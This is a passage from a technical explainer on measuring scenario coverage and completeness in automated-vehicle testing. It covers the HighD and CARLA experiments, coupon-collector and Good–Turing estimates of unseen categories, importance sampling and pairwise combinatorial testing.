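A van might stay within 50 metres for 20 seconds but belong to a scenario for only five of them. Actor-based coverage counts it in full. Actor-over-time coverage gives it a quarter of a point. If $s_a$ is the share of its relevant time that road user $a$ spends in at least one scenario, the measure is the average of these shares:

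$$\text{actor-over-time coverage} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s_a}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

### The motorway experiment

The researchers tried the measures on HighD, a collection of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as if it were the automated one, able to see others up to 100 metres away. This gave them 109,986 short drives, in which software found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Cruising behind another vehicle accounted for 102,308 of these, and merging into an occupied lane for only 819.

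Eighteen tags described the type, position, relative speed and movements of the surrounding vehicles. Ten categories and 18 tags make 180 cells, and every cell had at least ten examples, so tag-based coverage at $n = 10$ was 100%.

By the paper's counts, nine cells fall short at $n = 100$, but coverage is still about 97%. Eight of the nine involve a lane change by the observed vehicle. The recordings contain only 13 examples of that vehicle merging into an occupied lane while another vehicle moves to the left. Two vehicles changing lanes at once is an obvious collision risk, but a reader can't tell from the 97% score how rarely the recordings contain it.

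The choice of tags also makes the result look better than it is. None of the 18 describes the weather, the light or the road, so the 100% applies only to traffic. If the recordings contain no heavy rain, adding one tag for it would lower the score at $n = 10$ to about 95%.

Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either no nearby vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100%. The category is legitimate, since an automated vehicle can brake for a shadow on an empty road, but adding it would raise the score without any new recording or test. Two categories as vague as "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also give 100%.

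Improving one coverage measure can lower another. Adding categories tends to raise time-based coverage, but some of the new categories will be rare, which makes it harder to fill every cell in the tag table. Some cells can never be filled, such as the one for the tag "vehicle ahead in the same lane" in the category "no vehicle ahead". Others are very unlikely to be filled, since cut-ins, for example, hardly occur on a single-lane road. Errors in the extraction software also affect coverage, which rises if the software detects scenarios that did not happen.

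The actor-based results were more informative because they pointed to particular gaps. Only the main vehicles in each scenario counted as covered. All vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane were covered, but at 15 metres some were not, because in a traffic jam the second vehicle ahead can be that close. Vehicles in the next lane counted mainly when one vehicle overtook the other, and vehicles two lanes away never did. Coverage fell sharply once the researchers included traffic behind. A developer worried about rear-end collisions after needless braking would know from this which scenario categories to add.

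### Counting combinations with a tree

A database can have full tag coverage and still lack combinations of tags. In the small table above, there are 14 cut-ins in rain and ten at night, but there may be none on a rainy night. The 18 tags of the motorway experiment allow $2^{18}$, or 262,144, combinations in each category. The software found fewer scenarios than that in all ten categories together, so most combinations must be missing, though some of them are impossible.

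In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues count the combinations of features directly. They define each feature of a scenario by a logical formula that a computer can check against recorded data. For example, a pedestrian counts as crossing if at some moment they are in the vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A stretch of driving counts as junction driving if the vehicle is on a junction for at least 80% of the time. All stretches with the same features belong to the same class.

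Arranging the features in a tree removes some impossible combinations. Suppose that a road has either one lane or several in each direction, and that oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian and overtaking can each be present or absent. A plain list of these four features gives $2^4 = 16$ classes. If the tree allows overtaking only on multi-lane roads, there are four classes for single-lane roads and eight for multi-lane roads, 12 in all. Class coverage is then

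$$\text{SCC} = \frac{\text{number of classes observed}}{\text{number of classes in the tree}}.$$

In the paper's example, a car turns left at a junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Each of these three features can be present or absent, which gives eight classes. One recording covers one class, so coverage is 12.5%.

For a larger trial, they ran 100 five-minute drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians at a time. They analysed each drive from the point of view of every vehicle, which produced 1,104 hours of data in 113,767 stretches. They then classified the same data with a full tree and with smaller ones based on the six-layer model:

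| Features in the tree | Class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in various surroundings | over 90% |
| Behaviour of moving road users | 72% |
| Roads and moving road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. The first tree was full after 12,233 stretches, so the other 100,000 could not raise its score, although they contained much variation that the tree did not distinguish. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of features behind it, and a regulator comparing two developers would need both of them to use the same list.

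The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to review one by one, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. One such pair was a yield sign and dense traffic. The three simulated towns had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so more driving on the same maps would hardly have helped. Overtaking occurred in just 0.25% of stretches on multi-lane roads, and all five missing combinations of traffic events on those roads involved it. A tester could fill those gaps by staging overtaking.

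Random driving is an inefficient way to cover the rest. When the tree included roads and moving road users, three quarters of all stretches fell into 15 of the 175 observed classes. Counts of the rare classes can still support a statistical estimate of how much remains unseen.

Tree-based coverage has difficulty with Alexander's second condition. The number of classes in the tree is an upper bound on how many can occur, because a tree excludes only the impossible combinations its author thought to exclude. Schallau and colleagues do not consider it feasible to calculate which of the remaining classes can occur. If some cannot, 100% coverage is impossible. Testers can settle for covering every pair or triple of features (t-way coverage), which takes far fewer tests. The trial also relied on the simulator's perfect knowledge of where everything was, whereas real sensor data would put some stretches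 in the wrong class.

### Coverage, exposure, criticality and diversity

Coverage gives a rare event the same weight as a common one. To estimate risk, a developer also needs to know exposure, which is how often each event occurs. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues treats exposure as a separate kind of measure, such as the expected number of cut-ins per hour of driving. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, sorts exposure into rough classes from E1 to E4, with adjacent classes differing by about a factor of ten. Finer estimates come from recorded data, but the review finds that automated driving researchers seldom discuss how uncertain those estimates are.

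Criticality has to be measured separately. A database can contain ten cut-ins for every tag, each with a gap so large that the automated vehicle does not need to react. Time to collision would reveal this, as would the braking force needed to avoid a crash. Other measures use the energy of the impact. According to the review, no measure suits every scenario, so a single threshold for "critical" across a whole database would be misleading.

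Diversity is how much the scenarios in a set differ from one another. Ten cut-ins at 110 km/h with nearly the same gap fill a cell at $n = 10$ but test little more than one would. Engineers can find such near-duplicates by comparing parameter values, which is quick but does not show whether two scenarios pose different challenges to the vehicle. Comparing the full paths of all road users shows more of the interaction but takes more computation. It can also mislead if the paths differ mainly before anything relevant to safety happens.

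These properties can conflict. Highly critical scenarios are often rare, so a test suite full of them represents ordinary traffic poorly. The review calls for methods to balance and combine such measures, more standardisation, and validation against real-world data. It also recommends examining the reasons for a low score before acting on it, because a missing combination such as rain inside a tunnel is not a real gap. The 2024 paper does not settle how high each coverage figure should be.

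Measures of completeness are the least developed. In the review, the term usually refers to a single scenario description, which is incomplete if, say, the vehicles' speeds are missing. According to the review, Glasmacher and co-workers made the first explicit argument about whether a whole catalogue includes every relevant category. They call a catalogue complete when it captures all relevant driving situations "adequately", but they do not explain what "adequately" means. A developer therefore has no figure for its catalogue's completeness alongside the coverage score.

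### ISO 34505 and practice at Nuro

ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), published in June 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and derive test cases from test scenarios for systems at Level 3 and above. It includes methods and criteria for judging how well the tests cover the functional and technical requirements, the operational domain and the test criteria. It also addresses the frequency, criticality and complexity of scenarios, and how to optimise a prioritised set of tests.

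Requirement coverage and domain coverage need separate figures. If a requirement states that the vehicle must keep two seconds behind the car ahead, a test on a dry road at noon covers the requirement but leaves rain and darkness untested. A developer could therefore cover every requirement while testing only a small part of the domain.

Nuro, a Californian developer of self-driving software, has a team working on scenario coverage. Coverage has become more pressing for the company since it removed the safety driver from its test vehicles. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that Nuro was running driverless tests with Uber in the San Francisco Bay Area by late November, and that public rides were expected in early 2027.

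Nuro's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer* (2025) gives some idea of how the team works, though it describes duties rather than results. Engineers break a hierarchical "scenario space" into parts, develop algorithms for defining and evaluating coverage, and support the company's safety case. The desired qualifications include familiarity with set-cover algorithms, which look for the smallest selection of items that together include everything on a list. Such an algorithm could find a few scenarios that fill many cells of a tag table at once, but a suite cut to the minimum contains few combinations beyond those on the list.

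The advertisement also calls for statistical models for drawing conclusions from both random and non-random samples of tests. A random sample of ordinary driving shows how often the vehicle fails in traffic but contains few rare events. Engineers can select rare events on purpose, but the failure rate in that sample applies to the road only after they weight each event by how often it occurs there.

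By March 2026, Nuro was also creating scenes that its data lacked. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. An engineer who finds an empty cell for cut-ins on rainy nights can use this technique to create one instead of waiting for one to happen. The synthetic scene raises the coverage score as much as a recorded one would, but it doesn't show how often such cut-ins occur, and its value as a test depends on how realistic the simulated rain is.

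## Estimating which kinds of situation were never seen

A coverage score can't include a category that is missing from the list, but the recordings give some evidence about what is missing, and we can quantify it. If new kinds of situation were still turning up in the last week of data collection, there are probably more to come. Any single category still missing after a long period with nothing new must be rare.

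### Categories as coupons

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. Each scenario category corresponds to a sticker, and each recorded scenario to a purchase.

The developer estimates the probability of each known category from how often it occurs in the recordings, then adds a hypothetical category with probability $p$ and reduces the other probabilities slightly so that the total is still one. A computer draws random scenarios until every category has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. $S$ is the number of samples within which a share $\tau$ of the runs include every category. A developer who has more than $S$ samples and has seen no sign of a new category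 can stop collecting.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four catalogues, three of them invented and one based on American driving data. The table gives $S$ for $\tau = 95\%$, with a simple approximation in the last row:

| Catalogue | Rarest known category | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ | $p = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 categories | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 categories | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
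| City, 6 categories | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 categories | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Approximation | | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

The approximation needs no simulation. A category with probability $p$ stays out of $S$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^S \approx e^{-pS}$. Setting this equal to $1-\tau$ gives

$$S \approx \frac{\ln\big(1/(1-\tau)\big)}{p}.$$

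At 95% the numerator is about 3, so this is the "three times" rule for test kilometres applied to scenarios. It agrees with eight of the twelve simulated figures to within about 2%.

Two of the exceptions look like errors. For $p = 0.00001$, both motorway figures are about 11% higher than the approximation. Neither the known categories nor chance can explain this, because even the rarest known category would almost certainly appear within the first few thousand samples, and the standard deviation over 30 repetitions was less than 2,500. The paper's figures for 99% confidence are too high by the same proportion. All four figures would fit if the hypothetical category had probability 0.000009, so a slip in the simulation seems likely. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, later ran the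 same kind of simulation on other catalogues and got between 296,000 and 302,000.

The other two exceptions, 46,007 and 47,876, are correct but answer a different question. After $S$ samples, the chance that every category has appeared is roughly

$$\prod_i \big(1 - e^{-p_i S}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of category $i$. Common categories contribute factors very close to one, so the rarest ones determine the result. The larger city catalogue has fifteen known categories with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. If about five of them are at the bottom of that range, the formula gives 95% at around 46,000 samples. Most of that time goes on finding again what the developer has already found. To learn whether an unknown category with $p = 0.001$ exists, about 3,000 samples are enough for this catalogue too.

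Even the smallest $p$ in the table describes a fairly common event. The HighD motorway recordings yielded about five scenarios per kilometre, and at that rate a category with $p = 0.00001$ occurs once every 20,000 km. For a danger that occurs once every 100 million km, the rule requires 1.5 billion scenarios, or 300 million km of driving. Counting categories therefore takes as much driving for the rarest dangers as the distance-based proof it was meant to replace.

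### Many rare categories together

Hauer and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 45-category motorway catalogue. Its 50,000 samples exceed the 46,561 that the simulation requires for $p = 0.0001$ at 99% confidence, so they conclude that no category with a probability of at least 0.0001 is missing. This holds for any single category, but not for many rare categories together. If a hundred categories each had a probability of exactly 0.0001, each would have a 0.7% chance of being absent from 50,000 samples, and the chance that at least one was missing would be about 49%.

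Categories rarer than $p$ are a bigger problem, because the rule doesn't account for them, however many there are. If there are 100,000 kinds of odd event, each with a probability of one in a million, together they make up a tenth of all scenarios. After 50,000 samples, about 95% of these kinds are still missing, so nearly one scenario in ten belongs to no listed category. Yet each category with $p = 0.0001$ has very probably appeared by then.

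A developer can guard against this by freezing the list and then collecting fresh data. If $n$ new samples all fit the list, the combined probability of everything outside it is below $3/n$ at 95% confidence, however many categories that includes. For 50,000 samples the limit is 0.006%. This limit doesn't apply to the worked example, which used the same 50,000 samples to build the list and to test it. Even with fresh samples, a single one that didn't fit the list would raise the limit.

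When some samples don't fit, the developer needs an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all categories that have not yet appeared. The standard one is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once among $n$ samples. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it as a leave-one-out test. Take one sample away and ask whether its category appears anywhere among the rest. If it doesn't, that sample would have been a discovery. Repeating this for every sample gives the share of discoveries, and the samples that count are exactly those whose category appears once. In the example of the 100,000 odd events, about 4,760 would appear once, and 4,760 divided by 50,000 is the correct 9.5%.

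A more realistic database might hold 20,000 scenarios in 140 categories, with 60 of the categories appearing only once. The estimated missing mass is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. At five scenarios per kilometre, a car would meet an unlisted kind of situation about every 67 km. For the same database, the coupon rule shows only that any particular missing category probably accounts for less than 0.015% of scenarios. The two results are consistent if at least twenty categories are missing.

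With 60 one-offs in 20,000 samples, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$. For 20,000 samples, that is a typical error of 0.56 points, almost twice the estimate in this example, but it arises when roughly 40% of the samples are one-offs.

A very small missing mass is harder to estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a given percentage of its true size for every possible distribution. Good–Turing works when there are many rare categories and fails when their probabilities fall off quickly. If no category in the database appears exactly once, its estimate is zero, but this does not prove that the list is complete.

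Missing mass is also not a failure rate. A car may safely handle something no one listed, for instance by braking for an unfamiliar object as it would for any other, and it may fail in a category with thousands of examples.

### The heavy tail

Developers commonly respond to a surprise on the road by fixing the problem and continuing to test. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk to a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman used a calculation to show how little this may achieve. His example is a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles.

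If the surprises have 100 different causes, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer encounters each cause about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If they have 100,000 causes, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the developer encounters only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The developer logs about 1,000 surprises during testing either way, so they have to tell the two worlds apart by the number of causes that appear exactly once, not by the surprise rate. With 100 causes, hardly any would appear exactly once, while with 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, and Good–Turing would correctly predict that 99% of future surprises will be new. A team that logs failures by cause can make this check with little extra work.

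*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to a hypothetical programme with 100 million miles of recorded driving. Of the types of event that happen on average once per 100 million miles, 37% would be absent from the recordings. If there are many such types, together they would occur much more often than once per 100 million miles. Koopman and Wagner conclude that it may be economically infeasible to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 asks developers to reduce.

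The calculation assumes that each repair removes one cause, but repairs often remove more. For example, teaching a car to slow down wherever its view is blocked deals with many causes at once. Even so, in the example with 100,000 causes, each of the 1,000 repairs would have to remove 50 causes just to double the distance between surprises.

Some repairs also achieve less than intended. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Other surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding one, but the car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. A catalogue with entries for pedestrians, poles and stop signs would appear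 to cover both situations.

How heavy the tail of real traffic is remains an open question, and Koopman's slide on it also poses it as a question. The two worlds in the calculation are extremes, but if real traffic is anywhere near the second, no feasible amount of data collection will complete the catalogue, and the vehicle itself has to be able to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls for this ability, and for efforts to imagine classes of unusual situation from those already recorded.

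### What the samples have to be like

Both the coupon rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that recorded scenarios are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Driving data rarely fits this assumption, since a car in a traffic jam records the same category repeatedly, and one in a hailstorm can record thirty hail scenarios in an afternoon.

Pananjady and colleagues show how badly this can mislead. They consider a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to a random new one, with far more possible states than samples. If it jumps 1% of the time, the Good–Turing estimate averages at most 1%, while the true missing mass is above 75%. Almost every state appears several times in a row, so hardly any appear only once. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the error.

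Their correction counts a sample as a discovery if its category doesn't appear outside a window around that sample. In the database of 20,000 scenarios, the thirty hail scenarios would have counted as a well-documented category without the correction. With a one-day window, none has a match outside its window, so all thirty count as discoveries and the estimated missing mass rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. The mean squared error of the corrected estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples divided by the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its earlier state. If conditions take about 50 scenarios to change, 20,000 samples are equivalent to roughly 400 independent ones.

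The distribution also has to match that of the intended ODD. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Neither calculation would detect this gap, because situations seen only once on the plains provide no information about mountain roads. Processing can also distort the frequencies in a good data set. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their motorway recordings so that changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. That helps in training a model, but the category frequencies no longer match those on the road.

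A person or program must also be able to recognise a new category. The American data in Hauer's smallest catalogue came with six hand-made categories, and the researchers who compiled it mapped every recording to one of them, so they could not discover a seventh. Roßberg's software has the same limitation because it assigns each scenario to the nearest category, however far away that is. It would group a car swerving around a mattress with lane changes. Sensor errors instead inflate the estimate by adding false one-offs. If 20 of the 60 one-offs in the example were glitches, removing them would reduce the estimated missing mass by a third.

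### Finer categories need more data

Roßberg and colleagues used their software to divide the same motorway recordings into different numbers of categories. Each sample was a three-second clip of a vehicle and up to eight others around it, and the training set had 9,841 of them. They then calculated how many samples the coupon rule would require at 95% confidence:

| Categories | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ | $p = 0.00001$ |
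|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

At $p = 0.001$, the 9,841 clips are more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of what 128 require. Whether the same recordings are sufficient therefore depends on how many categories the software is set to use. The figures are approximate because the team capped simulation runs at 100,000.

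Hauer's finding that the number of categories makes no difference can be reconciled with the result of Roßberg and colleagues, who see a contradiction between the two. The rarest known category raises the number of samples required, as in Hauer's larger city catalogue, and splitting categories creates rare ones. A category with a single clip among 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and the rule requires about 29,500 samples to find it again, close to the 29,986 in the table. When $p$ is smaller than the probability of every known category, as in the last column, the number of categories hardly matters.

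If exactly one of the 128 categories really has a single clip, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is only 0.01%. The coupon rule's requirement of three times as much data would then reveal little about what is missing from the list.

Broad categories fill up quickly but mix situations that may challenge a vehicle in different ways. When Roßberg's team went from 64 to 253 categories, the error in reconstructing unseen clips from their category fell from 4.40 to 2.70, so the clips within each category were more alike. Predictions of what the vehicle would do next did not become more accurate, and the team found no reliable measure of the best number of categories. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives the arbitrary division of continuous parameters as one reason coverage criteria have not established when testing can stop.

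Dividing situations more finely can make almost any data set look sparse. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They measured the total probability of states with fewer than a set number of examples, which is a stricter test than whether a state has appeared at all. Dividing 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 observed states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. That probability rose at each step. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

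That 95% is, if anything, too low, because Pal and colleagues calculated it from observed frequencies, which give a state that never appeared a probability of zero. An autonomous vehicle developer could use the same measure, with Good–Turing for the unseen categories, to estimate how much traffic falls into categories with too few recordings to build tests from.

### Completeness as a yes-or-no property

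*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) treats coverage as a quantity and completeness as a state that a catalogue either has or lacks for a particular use. To argue that a catalogue is complete, a developer splits the claim into smaller ones, such as "the catalogue defines all the basic interactions between two road users", and tries to prove the opposite of each. The developer accepts a claim if the evidence refutes its opposite.

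Some of that evidence comes from prior knowledge. If a car relies on a radar that can't detect colour, the catalogue doesn't need to distinguish red lorries from white ones. The rest comes from data. Glasmacher and colleagues applied their catalogue of basic interactions to inD, a set of drone recordings from four urban junctions with 13,499 trajectories. Their software found 59,253 interactions, and every second of the recordings fitted at least one category. To make this a fair test, they required each category to be defined by what it includes, because a catch-all such as "everything that is not a vehicle" would include anything new and hide the gap in the catalogue.

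If the definitions were fixed beforehand and the trajectories were independent, the result would mean that at most about 0.02% of trajectories at those four junctions involve unlisted interactions. The researchers describe the data as far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They also assumed a system that responds only to other road users' movements, which leaves out perception failures.

The curves for newly found interactions and parameter values flattened as the data grew, at different rates for different parameters. Glasmacher and colleagues accept that a flattening curve doesn't establish completeness unless the developer also states how probable the remaining scenarios may be and with what confidence. A yes-or-no claim of completeness therefore needs a threshold like Hauer and colleagues' $p$ and $\tau$, both of which they admit are difficult to choose in advance. A complete catalogue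 can also become incomplete as traffic changes, so Glasmacher and colleagues want developers to keep checking it against current conditions.

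## Choosing the tests within each scenario

A developer that plans to test cut-ins still has to decide which ones to run. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter instead of a fixed value. In one example, the automated vehicle is up to 72 km/h faster than the car that moves in front of it, the gap between them is 10 to 100 metres, and the other car then brakes at 0 to 4.5 m/s². Engineers can pick concrete tests from these ranges in several ways. The choice matters because a method that is good at finding crashes may give no information about how often they would happen in traffic.

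### Grids and boundary values

The simplest procedure is a grid. Steps of 8 km/h, 10 metres and 0.5 m/s² give ten values per parameter and 1,000 tests, and the results form a map of where the vehicle crashes. Suppose the other car does not brake, and the automated vehicle reacts after half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². At a closing speed of 72 km/h (20 m/s), it gains 10 metres on the other car while reacting and another 25 while braking, so it needs a gap of 35 metres. It crashes in the test at 30 metres but not in the one at 40, so the grid locates the limit to within 10 metres. Most of the other tests are far from the limit, and the result at a closing speed of 8 km/h and a gap of 100 metres, for example, is predictable without a simulator.

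Boundary-value analysis tests only the ends of each range, because programmers often make mistakes there. Three parameters need only eight tests, one for each corner. The method works well for limits in the software, such as the speed at which a function switches off, but less well for the cut-in. No car could brake in time at the most dangerous corner and any car passes at the safest, so the border between crash and no crash runs through the middle of the ranges, where this method puts no tests.

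### From test results to a failure rate

Unlike these two methods, random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, accounts for how often each kind of cut-in occurs, because it draws the tests from frequencies recorded in traffic. The share of tests that the vehicle fails then estimates the share of real cut-ins that it would fail, provided that the recordings are representative and the simulator is accurate. But failures are rare, so a reliable estimate takes many tests. If the vehicle fails one cut-in in 10,000, a set of 10,000 random tests contains one failure on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred failures, which would require about a million tests.

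Importance sampling needs fewer. Testers run far more dangerous cut-ins than traffic contains and correct for this afterwards. As Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain, the correction weights each result by the ratio of the real distribution to the one used for testing. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of cut-in $x$ in traffic, $q(x)$ its probability in the test plan, and $F(x)$ equal to 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it passes. The estimated failure rate from $N$ tests is

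$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i).$$

Imagine 10,000 tests, divided by gap, which follow the real frequencies within each row:

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Tests | Failures | Weight per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 m | 94.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 9.49 |
| 20 to 50 m | 5% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.167 |
| Under 20 m | 0.1% | 6,000 | 300 | 0.00167 |

The weights of the three failures in the middle row add up to 0.5, and so do those of the 300 in the bottom row. Dividing the total of 1 by 10,000 tests gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 cut-ins. If the vehicle meets a cut-in every 20 km, it fails once every 200,000 km. Without the weights, 303 failures in 10,000 tests would give a rate of 3%, which is 300 times too high.

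A coverage percentage can't replace this calculation, because the failure rate depends on the test results and on how often each case occurs in real traffic, and coverage measures neither. All three rows contain plenty of tests, so their coverage is 100%. It would still be 100% if the vehicle had failed 3,000 of the close cut-ins, or if close cut-ins made up a tenth of traffic instead of a thousandth.

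Importance sampling is weakest in the top row, which covers large gaps. The testers ran few of these cut-ins because they looked harmless. Finding no failures in 1,000 tests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Since large gaps make up almost 95% of cut-ins, they could add about 28 failures per 10,000 cut-ins to the one already in the estimate. A large gap does leave room to brake, but a camera that cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky may miss the lorry at any distance. Choosing where to concentrate the tests also gets harder as the number of parameters grows, because the testers must already know roughly where the failures are.

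### Searching for crashes

Much of the research has gone into methods that look only for dangerous cases. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 such papers from 2017 to 2020. In a typical search, a program simulates some cut-ins and ranks them by criticality, for instance by the shortest time to collision. It then combines the worst ones, taking the gap from one and the closing speed from another, and repeats the process with the results. If the other car's whole path can vary, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to drive that car in ways that endanger the automated vehicle.

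A search of this kind gives engineers crashes to study and faults to fix, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, because the program picks cases by how dangerous they are, not by how often they occur. A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence of safety. Neurohr and colleagues point out that critical cases may lie in several separate regions of the parameter space, and an optimiser that has settled in one region may never reach the others. Repeating the search from different starting points helps but doesn't guarantee that it will find every region.

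The search results also depend on what the program measures. A program that minimises time to collision finds close cut-ins, but not the needless hard braking that puts the following car at risk. Neurohr and colleagues therefore want several criticality measures, each checked against real danger and given a justified threshold. Even then, the program can find only dangers that its parameters influence and its simulator reproduces. Zhang and colleagues note that harm can require both a triggering condition, such as glare that hides the car ahead, and a situation in which the resulting error matters, such as a short gap. A search over speeds and gaps covers the situations but leaves out the triggering conditions.

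### Covering every pair of values

Adding the weather and the light to the cut-in multiplies the combinations, but perhaps a failure never depends on all the factors at once. Combinatorial testing relies on this idea. For t-way coverage, every combination of values of any $t$ factors has to appear in at least one test. The table below, called a covering array, achieves it for pairs ($t = 2$):

| Test | Closing speed | Gap | Other car's braking | Conditions |
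|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km/h | 15 m | None | Dry |
| 2 | 20 km/h | 30 m | Gentle | Rain |
| 3 | 20 km/h | 60 m | Hard | Low sun |
| 4 | 40 km/h | 15 m | Gentle | Low sun |
| 5 | 40 km/h | 30 m | Hard | Dry |
| 6 | 40 km/h | 60 m | None | Rain |
| 7 | 60 km/h | 15 m | Hard | Rain |
| 8 | 60 km/h | 30 m | None | Low sun |
| 9 | 60 km/h | 60 m | Gentle | Dry |

Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine tests can include every pair of values from different factors. For example, test 4 combines a 15-metre gap with low sun, and test 7 combines hard braking with rain. This suite exposes the fault if the vehicle fails whenever the gap is short and the sun is low. It misses a fault that also requires a closing speed of 60 km/h, because it contains only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

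How large $t$ should be depends on the faults that software actually has. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of these studies, on medical device recalls, 109 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws in those recalls, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective for a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it found over 80% of certain planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

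If no failure in a system needs more than $t$ factors to trigger it, then testing all $t$-way combinations is as good as testing everything, as long as each factor has only a few distinct values. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of 20 inputs with ten values each, which have $10^{20}$ combinations. But covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that does so. Covering every combination of four values takes perhaps 20,000.

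The US standards institute NIST recommends 4-way to 6-way coverage for strong assurance. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says this still does not guarantee finding every defect, and an older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data behind the rule "certainly not conclusive".

Driving is harder to test this way than most of the software in these studies. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events, and that testers have to divide continuous quantities into classes whose members behave alike. A cut-in is a sequence of events with continuous speeds and distances. A neural network's mistake may also depend on thousands of pixels, which a short list of factors such as "rain" and "low sun" can't describe.

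### What happens between the tests

With all these methods, testers run a few tests and draw conclusions about many more cases, which is safe only if small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the outcome. Neurohr and colleagues call this smoothness and want evidence for it wherever testers assume it. Random sampling depends on it least, since the estimated failure rate is valid even if the vehicle behaves erratically. But testers need smoothness with any method if they want to predict the outcome of a particular cut-in they did not run.

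In the simple braking example, with a closing speed of 72 km/h and a gap of 50 metres, the vehicle avoids the other car with 15 metres to spare. The margin changes smoothly, shrinking by one metre for each metre off the gap, so this single test shows that every gap from 35 to 50 metres is safe at that speed. *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees* (Hungar, 2020) derives a stopping rule for simulations from assumptions about how the system works internally and how to express safety mathematically. Under some further conditions, meeting the rule implies that the tests are enough to show the system is safe. The guarantee assumes that the simulation is accurate.

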